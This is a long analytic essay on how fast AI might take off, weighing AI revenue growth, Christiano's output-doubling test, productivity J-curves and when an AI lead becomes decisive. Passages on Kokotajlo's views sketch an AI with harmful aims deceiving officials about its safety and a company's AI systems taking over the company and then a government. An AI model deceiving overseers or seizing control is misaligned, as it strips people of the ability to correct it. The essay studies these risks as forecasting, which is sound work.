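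OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Insiders said customers weren't spending more. Both this article and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) connect this with the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. If Anthropic has merely kept up its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, the two companies together now earn about $118 billion a year.

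### How far this is from tens of trillions

The slow view requires revenue at least fifty times as high as today's $200 billion before growth becomes explosive. How long that takes depends on which part of the recent record continues:

| Yearly growth | Time to reach $1 trillion | Time to reach $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4.0 years | 9.6 years |
| 2-fold | 2.3 years | 5.6 years |
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years |
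| 4.7-fold | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 7.5-fold | 0.8 years | 1.9 years |

You and Bye similarly calculate that threefold growth would make AI as large as today's world economy in about six years. They argue that either growth slows within that time or AI reshapes the whole economy. They describe their reasoning as done "very naively" and don't offer it as a forecast.

The table also shows that the slow view now depends heavily on when an explosion happens. Even if revenue grows 7.5-fold in the coming year, it will reach only $1.5 trillion, about 1.5% of world output, so an explosion in 2027 would be well within Christiano's range for fast takeoff. In 2023 he named one realistic way to expect a fast takeoff without being surprised by any of the revenue so far, which was to expect AGI too soon for weaker AI to grow large. He was describing other people's views at the time.

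Christiano has since moved a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff. The revenue test, on its original range of $10 million to $10 trillion, would lower his earlier 30% chance of fast takeoff to about 11%. Yet in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. The two figures don't contradict each other, because revenue is only one kind of evidence and signs that AI is automating AI research can outweigh it. But the revenue test now does little to support a slow takeoff in the sense he originally meant.

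Revenue could also jump after AGI without much warning. Todd estimates that the world's chips could run the equivalent of about 100 million workers with GPT-5's abilities. When he wrote, renting an advanced chip that could run about ten such workers cost $2 an hour, or 20 cents per worker. He expects that if AI could fully substitute for a remote human worker, the price of computing power could rise towards typical US white-collar wages, about $50 per hour of work. At that price, 100 million workers doing 2,000 hours a year would earn $10 trillion.

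This calculation is generous, because a human-level AI might need far more computing power than GPT-5, and businesses couldn't find work for 100 million new employees overnight. But it shows that the stock of chips doesn't necessarily limit revenue to its present level. Revenue could rise from $200 billion to $10 trillion mainly because AI becomes more capable, which is roughly what Byrnes expected.

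### Slower sales and faster research

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before late 2025. Sales growth slowed during the same months. Several explanations are possible, and some fit the figures better than others.

Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic said that lower prices and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%.

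A shortage of chips could explain more. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion in one quarter, and it blamed its operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs it much more than capacity under long contracts. A laboratory short of computing power has to choose between selling it and using it for research. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about thirteen times its annualised revenue, so it evidently expects to sell far more AI than it does now.

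Another explanation, from You and Bye, is that revenue rises in spurts when AI becomes good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023 after ChatGPT appeared, and then slowed to threefold growth. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If so, the early customers have now signed up, and the next spurt will come only when AI can take on large projects or white-collar work outside programming. This explanation fits the timing well, since revenue growth accelerated in early 2026, soon after Anthropic's models began improving faster. It also fits METR's finding that the models are weaker at judgement than at well-specified tasks, because many office jobs require judgement.

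A few months of slower sales don't show that METR was wrong, or that the market for AI is nearly full. But if laboratories kept doubling their pace of research while customer spending stayed about the same, that lasting gap would look very much like the start of a fast takeoff. Christiano's test can't detect this, because slow revenue growth counts as an absence of evidence under that test.

### Forecasting automated coding from revenue

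The AI Futures Project uses revenue more narrowly, to estimate when AI will automate programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model tracks "effective compute", which counts both the computing power behind an AI model and the software improvements that make that power more productive. To forecast a date, the forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

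Originally they relied only on METR's time horizons. In August 2026 they added revenue and "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) as other ways to set the requirement. All three methods use something people can already measure to judge how far today's AI is from an Automated Coder.

The simplest version of the uplift method starts from Kokotajlo's central guess that AI made engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He guessed that this gain doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speedup, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

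The three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which surprised the forecasters and made them somewhat more confident. Each forecaster weighted the methods differently. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder, assuming developers go as fast as they can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

Revenue is harder to game than the other two measures, which is why Todd calls it his favourite benchmark. Companies don't usually pay billions of dollars for AI that isn't useful to them. The other measures can mislead because employees can misjudge how much AI helps them, and the longest tasks in a test may be too short for the newest models. But revenue also depends on prices, chip supplies and how quickly customers adopt new tools, none of which determines whether AI can replace Anthropic's programmers. The AI Futures forecasters prefer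 coding uplift, which is closer to what they want to predict. The fact that the methods agreed in August is also less reassuring now, because OpenAI's sales have stalled while METR's findings have led the group to forecast earlier dates.

### What revenue leaves out

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, which can be very different from how much AI does. Someone who uses a free chatbot every day to study or draft letters adds nothing to revenue unless the company sells advertising alongside the answers. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing quickly, so some free use may start to add to revenue without becoming any more useful.

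Revenue also understates growth in AI's work when prices fall. If a company halves its prices and customers buy twice as much, AI does twice the work for the same revenue. This particularly affects Anthropic, because MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its income comes from charging for the tokens its models process. The price can also be far below the value of the work. In Todd's example, a coding agent does a task for 30 cents that would take a person an hour and cost $30. Multiplying all AI revenue by a hundred on that basis would put AI's work at $20 trillion a year, a fifth of world output. That estimate is too high because people buy many tasks at 30 cents that they would never have bought at $30.

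Payments between AI firms inflate simple totals of AI revenue. Suppose a company sells a coding tool for $100 a month and pays $60 of that to Anthropic for the model behind it. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $160, though the customer spent only $100. Exponential View's estimate removes this double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud providers differently. OpenAI counts only its own share of the customer's payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

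AI revenue excludes the work AI does inside the laboratories, which is its most serious omission for judging takeoff speed. When Claude helps Anthropic's researchers design an experiment, no customer pays for it. A company could run millions of automated researchers and report less revenue than before, because the researchers were using chips that had served paying customers. Christiano identified part of this problem in 2023, noting that revenue depends on whether a transaction happens within one firm or between two. He suggested that cost might be a more reliable measure, especially if large technology companies reinvest most of what AI produces.

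The price of computing power would be another useful check. Todd expects it to rise as AI workers become more valuable, whether a laboratory sells their work or uses it internally. Chip rental prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. Demand from either customers or laboratories could raise the price, but if it kept rising while AI companies' sales stayed flat, the laboratories' own research would be a likely cause.

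## Why fast AI progress may barely show in economic output

World output, which Christiano's test uses, leaves out even more than AI revenue does. Some critics of the test think AI could determine the world's future before growth changes at all. Many economists expect modest growth because even very good AI may leave many things as expensive as before.

### Losing control before growth picks up

In an early essay, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the most important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and faster economic growth, each after some delay. But the two may depend on different abilities and follow after different delays, so Kokotajlo saw no reason to expect them at the same time. He thought the point of no return would probably come first.

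Several of his examples depend on cost and time. To replace workers throughout the economy, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI strategist. A company with a great new product still has to test it, build factories and win customers from established firms, which can take longer than a coup. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI to themselves. An AI with harmful aims might at first only need to convince officials that its developers' safety methods had worked, without having to conquer anyone.

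Kokotajlo also described two cases that Christiano's test seems to misclassify. In the first, weaker AI is very profitable, people have seen alarming accidents and many companies are competing, but new products take years to spread. Growth then goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, so the takeoff counts as fast even though people had all the warning that a slow one is supposed to provide. In the second, a government requisitions its country's computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

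An AGI probably wouldn't stay that expensive for long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $10,000 hour would cost about $770 after one year. After two, it would cost $59, which is close to an American office worker's wage, but those two years would still be plenty of time for a coup.

Kokotajlo cited European colonialism as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, yet world output only began to grow quickly around 1850. Christiano replied that growth was already remarkable by 1700 in the countries that mattered. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population growth had never averaged as much as 0.1% a year over any long period before 1500. Kokotajlo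 accepted that this weakened his example.

Christiano also expects companies to develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, so that weaker AI can speed up the economy in the months or years before much better AI appears. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, he called world output "a good barometer" of AI's other effects, including military ones. An AI that could win a war would presumably be useful to many businesses too. But most of Kokotajlo's examples concern how long businesses take to use an AI, and a measure that lags by two years would not help much in preparing for those other effects.

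### Staying on trend until the end

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether growth would change before superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ended. He thinks output tends to return to trend after a disturbance, and that only an AI able to act without anyone's permission could move it off trend permanently. He also expects the decisive AI to be a research prototype, because the best prototypes are always far ahead of anything on sale.

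In his 2018 essay, Christiano had argued that existing AI was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick to deploy, so there should be a period in between when deployment takes an intermediate time. During the exchange he predicted other signs, such as hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on automated AI research, a frantic expansion of chip-making and enormous valuations for AI companies. Yudkowsky pointed out that the prices of Tesla shares and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. When Christiano suggested that both research spending and revenue might reach trillions, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

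Five years later, companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, which is much of what Christiano described. But world output has stayed close to its trend, as Yudkowsky predicted. An AI boom can evidently become very large without changing the world's growth rate much, so investment is a better early warning than output.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower output at first. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output and employment before raising them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because its graph dips before it climbs.

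Imagine an insurer whose 100 employees settle 100,000 claims a year. It buys an AI system, and ten employees spend the next two years cleaning up old records, rewriting procedures and training their colleagues instead of settling claims. In each of those years the insurer settles 90,000 claims with the same payroll, so its measured productivity is 10% lower. In the third year the ten return to claims, and the 100 employees settle 130,000.

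Part of the dip comes from how national statistics measure output. During those two years the ten employees were making the company better organised, which is valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count that as output. They therefore understate productivity during the reorganisation and exaggerate the improvement afterwards. Measured productivity rises by 44% when the work ends, although the insurer settles only 30% more claims than it did before buying the AI.

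New technologies can take decades to noticeably raise economic output. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of power in the US economy until 1920. Steam added only 0.2% a year to productivity growth for twenty years, and 0.38% for another twenty. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, one debater observes that the effects of electricity, modern chemistry and computers are all hard to see on a chart of American growth, which has stayed near 2% a year throughout.

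AI may not follow the same schedule. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to switch to electricity, whereas AI could eventually do much of its own installation, including the record-cleaning and training in the example above. Building data centres also counts as investment, so it raises measured output straight away, unlike the insurer's reorganisation. The J-curve is hard to test as an explanation early on, because its first years look the same as those of a disappointing technology.

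### Working out Christiano's test

Even without any delay, smooth progress can fail Christiano's test, as in the earlier example of AI output that grows twentyfold a year. To find where the line between slow and fast falls, suppose people produce 1 unit a year, AI produces a, and AI's output grows g-fold every year. Total output is 1 + a now and 1 + ga a year later, so it doubles within the year if

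1 + ga = 2(1 + a), which gives a = 1/(g − 2).

The first one-year doubling therefore begins when AI's output reaches a fraction a = 1/(g − 2) of human output. Four years earlier that fraction was a/g⁴, so total output grew by a factor of (1 + a)/(1 + a/g⁴) over those four years.

| Yearly growth of AI output (g) | AI output when the one-year doubling begins, relative to human output | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Verdict |
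|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% | Slow |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% | Borderline |
| 4.7-fold | 37% | 37% | Fast |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% | Fast |

At g = 3, total output almost exactly doubles over the four years, and it would more than double if human output also grew by 1% a year. At g = 10, the economy grows by about 1% in one year, 11% in the next and 100% in the year after.

The 4.7-fold row uses the 2025 growth rate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue. If AI's output kept growing at that pace until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would be fast. Christiano later did a similar calculation and thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, nearly all of it on cases close to the borderline.

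One reason he didn't go higher was complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. He gave about a 30% chance that one form of complementarity, in which AI does the short tasks and people do the long ones, would be enough by itself to make takeoff clearly slow.

A simple formula for complementarity is

total output = 1 + a + 2√a

where the last term is the extra that people and AI produce by working together. If AI alone would produce 1% as much as people, the two together produce 21% more than people alone. The economy therefore starts to grow noticeably while AI is still small, and a one-year doubling comes after a longer build-up. At g = 10, output grows by 52% over the previous four years instead of 12.5%. The borderline between slow and fast moves from about g = 3 to about g = 5.6.

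However, complementarity also makes g harder to observe. If AI revenue equals what AI adds to output, this formula implies that early revenue grows only √g-fold a year. Revenue growth of 4.7-fold would then correspond to a g of about 22. Output would grow by only 27% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so takeoff would still be fast. If AI revenue keeps growing as it did in 2025, then, this kind of complementarity isn't enough to make takeoff slow. AI's growth also has to slow down before AI becomes a large part of the economy. That may well happen, since the construction of power stations and chip factories can't speed up fivefold every year.

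Whether takeoff looks fast or slow may also depend on how statisticians value automated AI research. If they valued it at what human researchers would charge for the same work, measured output could rise years earlier than if they counted only what customers buy. Christiano thought some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

### What AI cannot make cheaper

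Stronger complementarity can hold output down. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper, such as software and legal advice, and half on things it can't, such as land and home nursing. Suppose they also always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half free, their usual purchases cost half as much, so the same money buys twice as much of both, and output doubles and then stops growing.

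Under these assumptions, cutting the price of the first half by a factor of ten raises output 1.8-fold, and cutting it by a factor of ten thousand raises output only 2.0-fold. An AI a thousand times as productive as another would therefore raise output only slightly more. Christiano's test would also work poorly, because output could double over four years and then never double again.

If AI makes a fraction s of spending free, output rises to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level, provided people don't change the mix of what they buy. If software were 2% of spending, making it free would raise output by about 2%. If AI made 90% of spending free, output would rise tenfold.

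Economists call a related pattern the Baumol effect. When a sector becomes very productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy usually shrinks. Inference Magazine's example is farming, which mechanisation reduced to 0.8% of output. Most spending then goes to essential services that remain hard to automate, such as healthcare and education, and these hold back overall growth. In the magazine's model, AI adds 3 to 9 percentage points to annual growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end. Added to today's growth of about 3%, that would double world output in six to twelve years, which is extremely fast by historical standards but slower than Christiano's four-year doubling.

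The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call tasks that hold everything else back "weak links." In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they use the history of US automation to calibrate a model in which machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth in the model speeds up, but so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

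Epoch AI's GATE model projects much faster growth. It links the computing power and software behind AI, the share of tasks AI can do, and an economy that can invest its output in more AI. Tasks are complements in GATE too, but in typical runs growth accelerates sharply before AI can do all of them. Much of the difference comes from how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer that pace from decades of automation by ordinary machines, while in GATE it depends on investment in computing power, which responds to the enormous profits from automation. The last few years look much more like GATE's investment boom than like the gradual spread of earlier machines, though real investors have less foresight than those in the model.

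Weak links also stop limiting output once AI can do the work. If robots learn to build houses and nurse patients, the goods and services in the half of spending that AI couldn't affect start to get cheaper too. Christiano argued that this wouldn't cause a sudden jump, because by the time machines completely replaced people in a process, people would be contributing only modestly to it. Yudkowsky answered that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses, or of how computers came to play Go without human help. If many tasks each have one step that still needs a person, and AI learns those steps at about the same time, output could grow slowly for years and then very quickly.

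New products could hide growth even in a fully automated economy. Statisticians calculate growth by averaging the growth of different goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Today's goods could become so plentiful that people spend only a fiftieth of their income on them and the rest on something AI has just made possible, whose supply isn't growing. If production of all the old goods then doubled every year, measured growth would be 100% divided by 50, or 2%. This is more a theoretical possibility than a forecast, since output of the new products could just as easily grow fastest.

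### What the statistics miss

Output figures already leave out some of AI's contribution. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that quality-adjusted American AI production grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026). Yet they put the AI sector at only about $250 billion in 2025. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), they explain that prices for a given level of ability fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. Semiconductors followed the same pattern for decades, becoming vastly better while their share of the economy stayed modest.

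Statisticians could adjust for improvements in AI quality, as they already do for computers. But most AI that businesses buy is an input to other products, and output statistics count only final products. If a bank's AI becomes twenty times as capable but the bank serves its customers no better, measured output doesn't rise, and it isn't obvious that it should.

Chips create another gap in the output statistics. When an American company buys an imported chip, the purchase adds to investment but also to imports, which statisticians subtract, so it has no net effect on US output. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) found that the figures also omit much of the value Nvidia creates by designing chips in the United States, because the chips are manufactured and sold abroad. This lowers measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, and Epoch AI thinks the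 gap could reach 2 points by 2028. An error of that size would matter, but it would be too small to hide growth of 19% a year.

### Automating research or everything else

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think AI will visibly change the economy before it transforms science. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that research contributes surprisingly little to growth. American output per hour of work has risen by about 1.9% a year since 1988, and they attribute only about a fifth of that, 0.4 points, to spending on research and development. About half comes from more equipment per worker, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American employers also spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating ordinary work should be worth far more than automating research.

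Erdil and Barnett also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job and judged that AI could do only six by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and planning studies. An AI that could do all this could also do most other jobs, so they expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it automates research. They predict a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, with waves of automation that everyone notices well before growth becomes explosive.

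Erdil's colleague Tamay Besiroglu made a similar point in a 2025 interview with Patel, comparing talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Steam power mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

This argument is strong on where most of AI's economic value will eventually come from, but weaker on what happens first. An AI laboratory can automate its own research even if other uses of AI are more valuable to the economy, and its researchers don't have to do physical work like preparing tissue samples. The historical figures also come from a period when the number of researchers grew slowly, so they are a poor guide to the effect of adding millions more. So far, AI has advanced further into AI research than into most ordinary office work, the opposite of the order Erdil and Barnett expected.

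### How far AI has spread

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. That is a low bar, and only 16% use AI every day.

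The effects on profits and productivity are smaller still. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% above a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. The economy grew quickly, at an annual rate of 4.3%, but *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributes the upward revision to that figure to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. Much of AI's visible effect on growth therefore comes from companies building data centres, and much less from other companies using AI.

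These figures fit both the J-curve and the view that today's AI isn't very useful to most firms. One way to tell the two apart would be to follow the earliest adopters. If the J-curve explains the figures, companies that reorganised around AI in 2024 should soon pull clearly ahead of similar companies that didn't.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They think regulators could reduce this delay by redesigning trials, and companies could do so by running more of the tests on computers. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which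 argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks whose results are easy to check and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation.

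The usual reply is that an AI laboratory can avoid nearly all of these obstacles by using its AI internally. Its researchers can start using a better model the day after it is built, without waiting for regulatory approval or training customers. Clinical trials delay new cures but not new AI models. The main obstacles to automated AI research, such as the supply of chips for experiments, lie inside the laboratory or in its supply chain.

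AI can improve quickly while the economy adopts it slowly, and this combination makes a fast takeoff more likely. If hospitals, banks and ministries take twenty years to adopt AI while laboratories improve it every few months, very powerful AI will arrive in an economy that weaker AI has barely changed. Slow adoption is therefore consistent with a slow takeoff only if laboratory progress is also slow, or if each new generation of AI depends on what the wider economy supplies.

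This is a good reason to watch AI laboratories as well as growth figures. Sarma and colleagues say the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest revising forecasts of a distant AGI once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's August figure of 26% was about half of that threshold, if work that Claude leads counts as automated.

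## When a lead in AI becomes decisive, and who could hold one

If laboratories improve AI every few months while everyone else takes years to adopt it, one laboratory or country could end up far ahead of the rest. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination" (quoted from his book in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*). A laboratory or country has this advantage if it could impose its will on everyone else, even if it never does.

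Most kinds of dominance fall far short of a decisive lead. For most of the past two decades, Google handled about nine in ten of the world's web searches, but judges could still order it to change how it did business. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but that doesn't let ASML or the Netherlands give orders to other countries.

A military lead comes closer to being decisive. Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book debated whether that was enough to take over the world. One thought the United States could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany,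 and that it had good air defences. KatjaGrace, who ran the group, added that even if the country could have done it, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it hard. The Soviet Union had its own bomb after four years. A temporary lead is decisive only if its holder can use it to stop others from catching up.

The standard for a decisive lead also changes over time. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry, notes that a technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Some people who want their country to win an AI race want less than a decisive advantage. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority" for a coalition of democracies, which would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

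### How a head start grows

Bostrom thought a single project was more likely to gain a decisive advantage in a faster takeoff. Suppose the second-best project is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligence almost six months before its rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts twenty years, the two projects stay close together throughout. But according to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought the leader might win "even if the takeoff is not fast". He expected progress to accelerate once AI did most of the work of improving itself, which would widen the gap between the projects.

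A simple formula shows how much a lead is worth:

lead in years at the old pace = calendar lead × speedup of progress

| Calendar lead | Progress at 2 times the old pace | At 20 times | At 400 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 3 months | 2.3 years | 46 years |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5 years | 100 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 10 years | 200 years |
| 12 months | 2 years | 20 years | 400 years |

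A country one year ahead of its rivals in military technology might not notice its lead, but a lead of two hundred years would be like facing muskets and sailing ships with today's weapons.

The length of a decisive lead is hard to estimate. Kokotajlo has guessed that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a thirty-year lead would have let one great power conquer the rest. By that standard, a six-month lead becomes decisive when progress is 60 times as fast as before, and a three-month lead when it is 120 times as fast. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He asks readers to imagine the military progress of the twentieth century happening in less than a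 decade, a speedup of more than ten. At that rate, one to three years are worth at least ten to thirty at the old pace, which is roughly consistent with Kokotajlo's guess. But defeating an army like Iraq's is much easier than dominating the world. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition went home without removing its government.

An accelerating takeoff can also turn a small gap in AI capability into a large one, even if the leader's head start in months stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress is slow at first, so the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway. When takeoff begins, a rival six months behind trails by 6% of the total distance. If the rival stayed six months behind, the same equations imply that it would trail by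 71% when the leader finished.

### When followers speed up too

Kokotajlo found a problem with the formula in his own work. In 2019 he argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times as fast. If a thirty-year lead was decisive during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years should be decisive during takeoff. Technology companies often have leads that long. He thought the leader could keep its lead for a few years, because one company can guard its ideas much better than a whole industrial economy can.

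A few months later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he concluded that the last step was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose the world discovers 200 useful ideas a year, and the leading project has 100 that nobody else knows. Its rivals need six months to catch up. Now suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, so the world discovers 2,000 ideas a year. What happens to the lead depends on who gets the new ideas:

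- If nearly all the new ideas are public, the leader still has about 100 secrets, and its rivals can now match them in 18 days. Ten times 18 days is six months, so at the old pace the lead is worth exactly what it was before.
- If every project keeps its ideas secret and speeds up in the same way, the second project stays six months behind. The gap grows to 1,000 ideas, which is worth five years at the old pace.

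Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

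The calendar lead in the formula therefore has to be the lead at the time of the speedup, and today's lead may be a poor guide to it. The source of the speedup also explains much of the connection between takeoff speed and control. In a software intelligence explosion, the acceleration comes from AI working inside a laboratory on ideas it can keep to itself, so a lead in months can survive. In a slow takeoff, much of the acceleration comes from better chips, tools and methods that many companies develop and sell to one another.

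Christiano thinks that even a year's lead would be very hard to get in a slow takeoff. In discussing Kokotajlo's essay, he argued that a project that kept its AI to itself would fall behind projects that traded. It would still need chips, energy and other companies' technology, and in a booming economy its savings would soon be small next to its rivals' revenue. He had made a related point in the 2014 reading group, which was discussing a claim that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. With world output at $100 trillion, it would be a tenth.

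He did see one way for a small company to win. AI research could go from a tiny part of the world's resources to nearly all that mattered, so that a company with 0.01% of those resources would then hold 90%. But he thought this would matter only if the change was fast and surprised most people.

This argument is strong for companies but weaker for countries. Christiano agreed that a major power might get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that the time this takes could shrink as progress accelerated. A government doesn't have to sell its AI to fund research, since it can tax the boom in the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo answered that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism with AI's help and perhaps "some skullduggery", usually after the company's own AI systems have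 taken over the company. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the world's strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

The corrected argument still leaves some room for a decisive lead in a slow takeoff. A commenter on the review suggested that leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. Leading companies can also attract more talent and investment, or lobby for rules that hold back their competitors.

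### Copying and buying

Followers also learn from the leader, so they usually catch up faster than their own research would allow. Gan tries to measure this effect with a model. In it, the follower closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month by copying, in addition to making its own discoveries. At the start, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap. Copying helps less as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy, so the follower has to do more of the work itself. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would close the same gap in 4.4 months. These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for any real country. Gan took the six- and 12-month figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose the model's other values to match them.

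The difference between 12 months and 4.4 months matters for anyone deciding whether to pause. A company can be six months ahead of two rivals and have much less time before one of them catches up. That time also shrinks during a pause if chips keep accumulating. When Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, a follower that would have needed 12 months at the start of a joint pause needs 5.7 months after two years. Although neither side's AI has improved, breaking the agreement has become more tempting and each side has less time to respond to cheating.

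Rivals can also buy access to the leader's AI. A laboratory can sell answers without revealing how its model works, much as Google sells advertising without publishing its search algorithm. Buyers can use the AI, including for their own research, which narrows the gap in what each side can do. They lose that benefit as soon as the leader stops selling, whereas a rival that has copied how to build the AI keeps it.

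### Turning knowledge into power

Even if a laboratory has two hundred years' worth of new science, someone still has to build and test weapons based on it, and train people or machines to use them. If that takes eight months, a six-month lead may not be enough, because by then the follower has the same designs and may have started building too.

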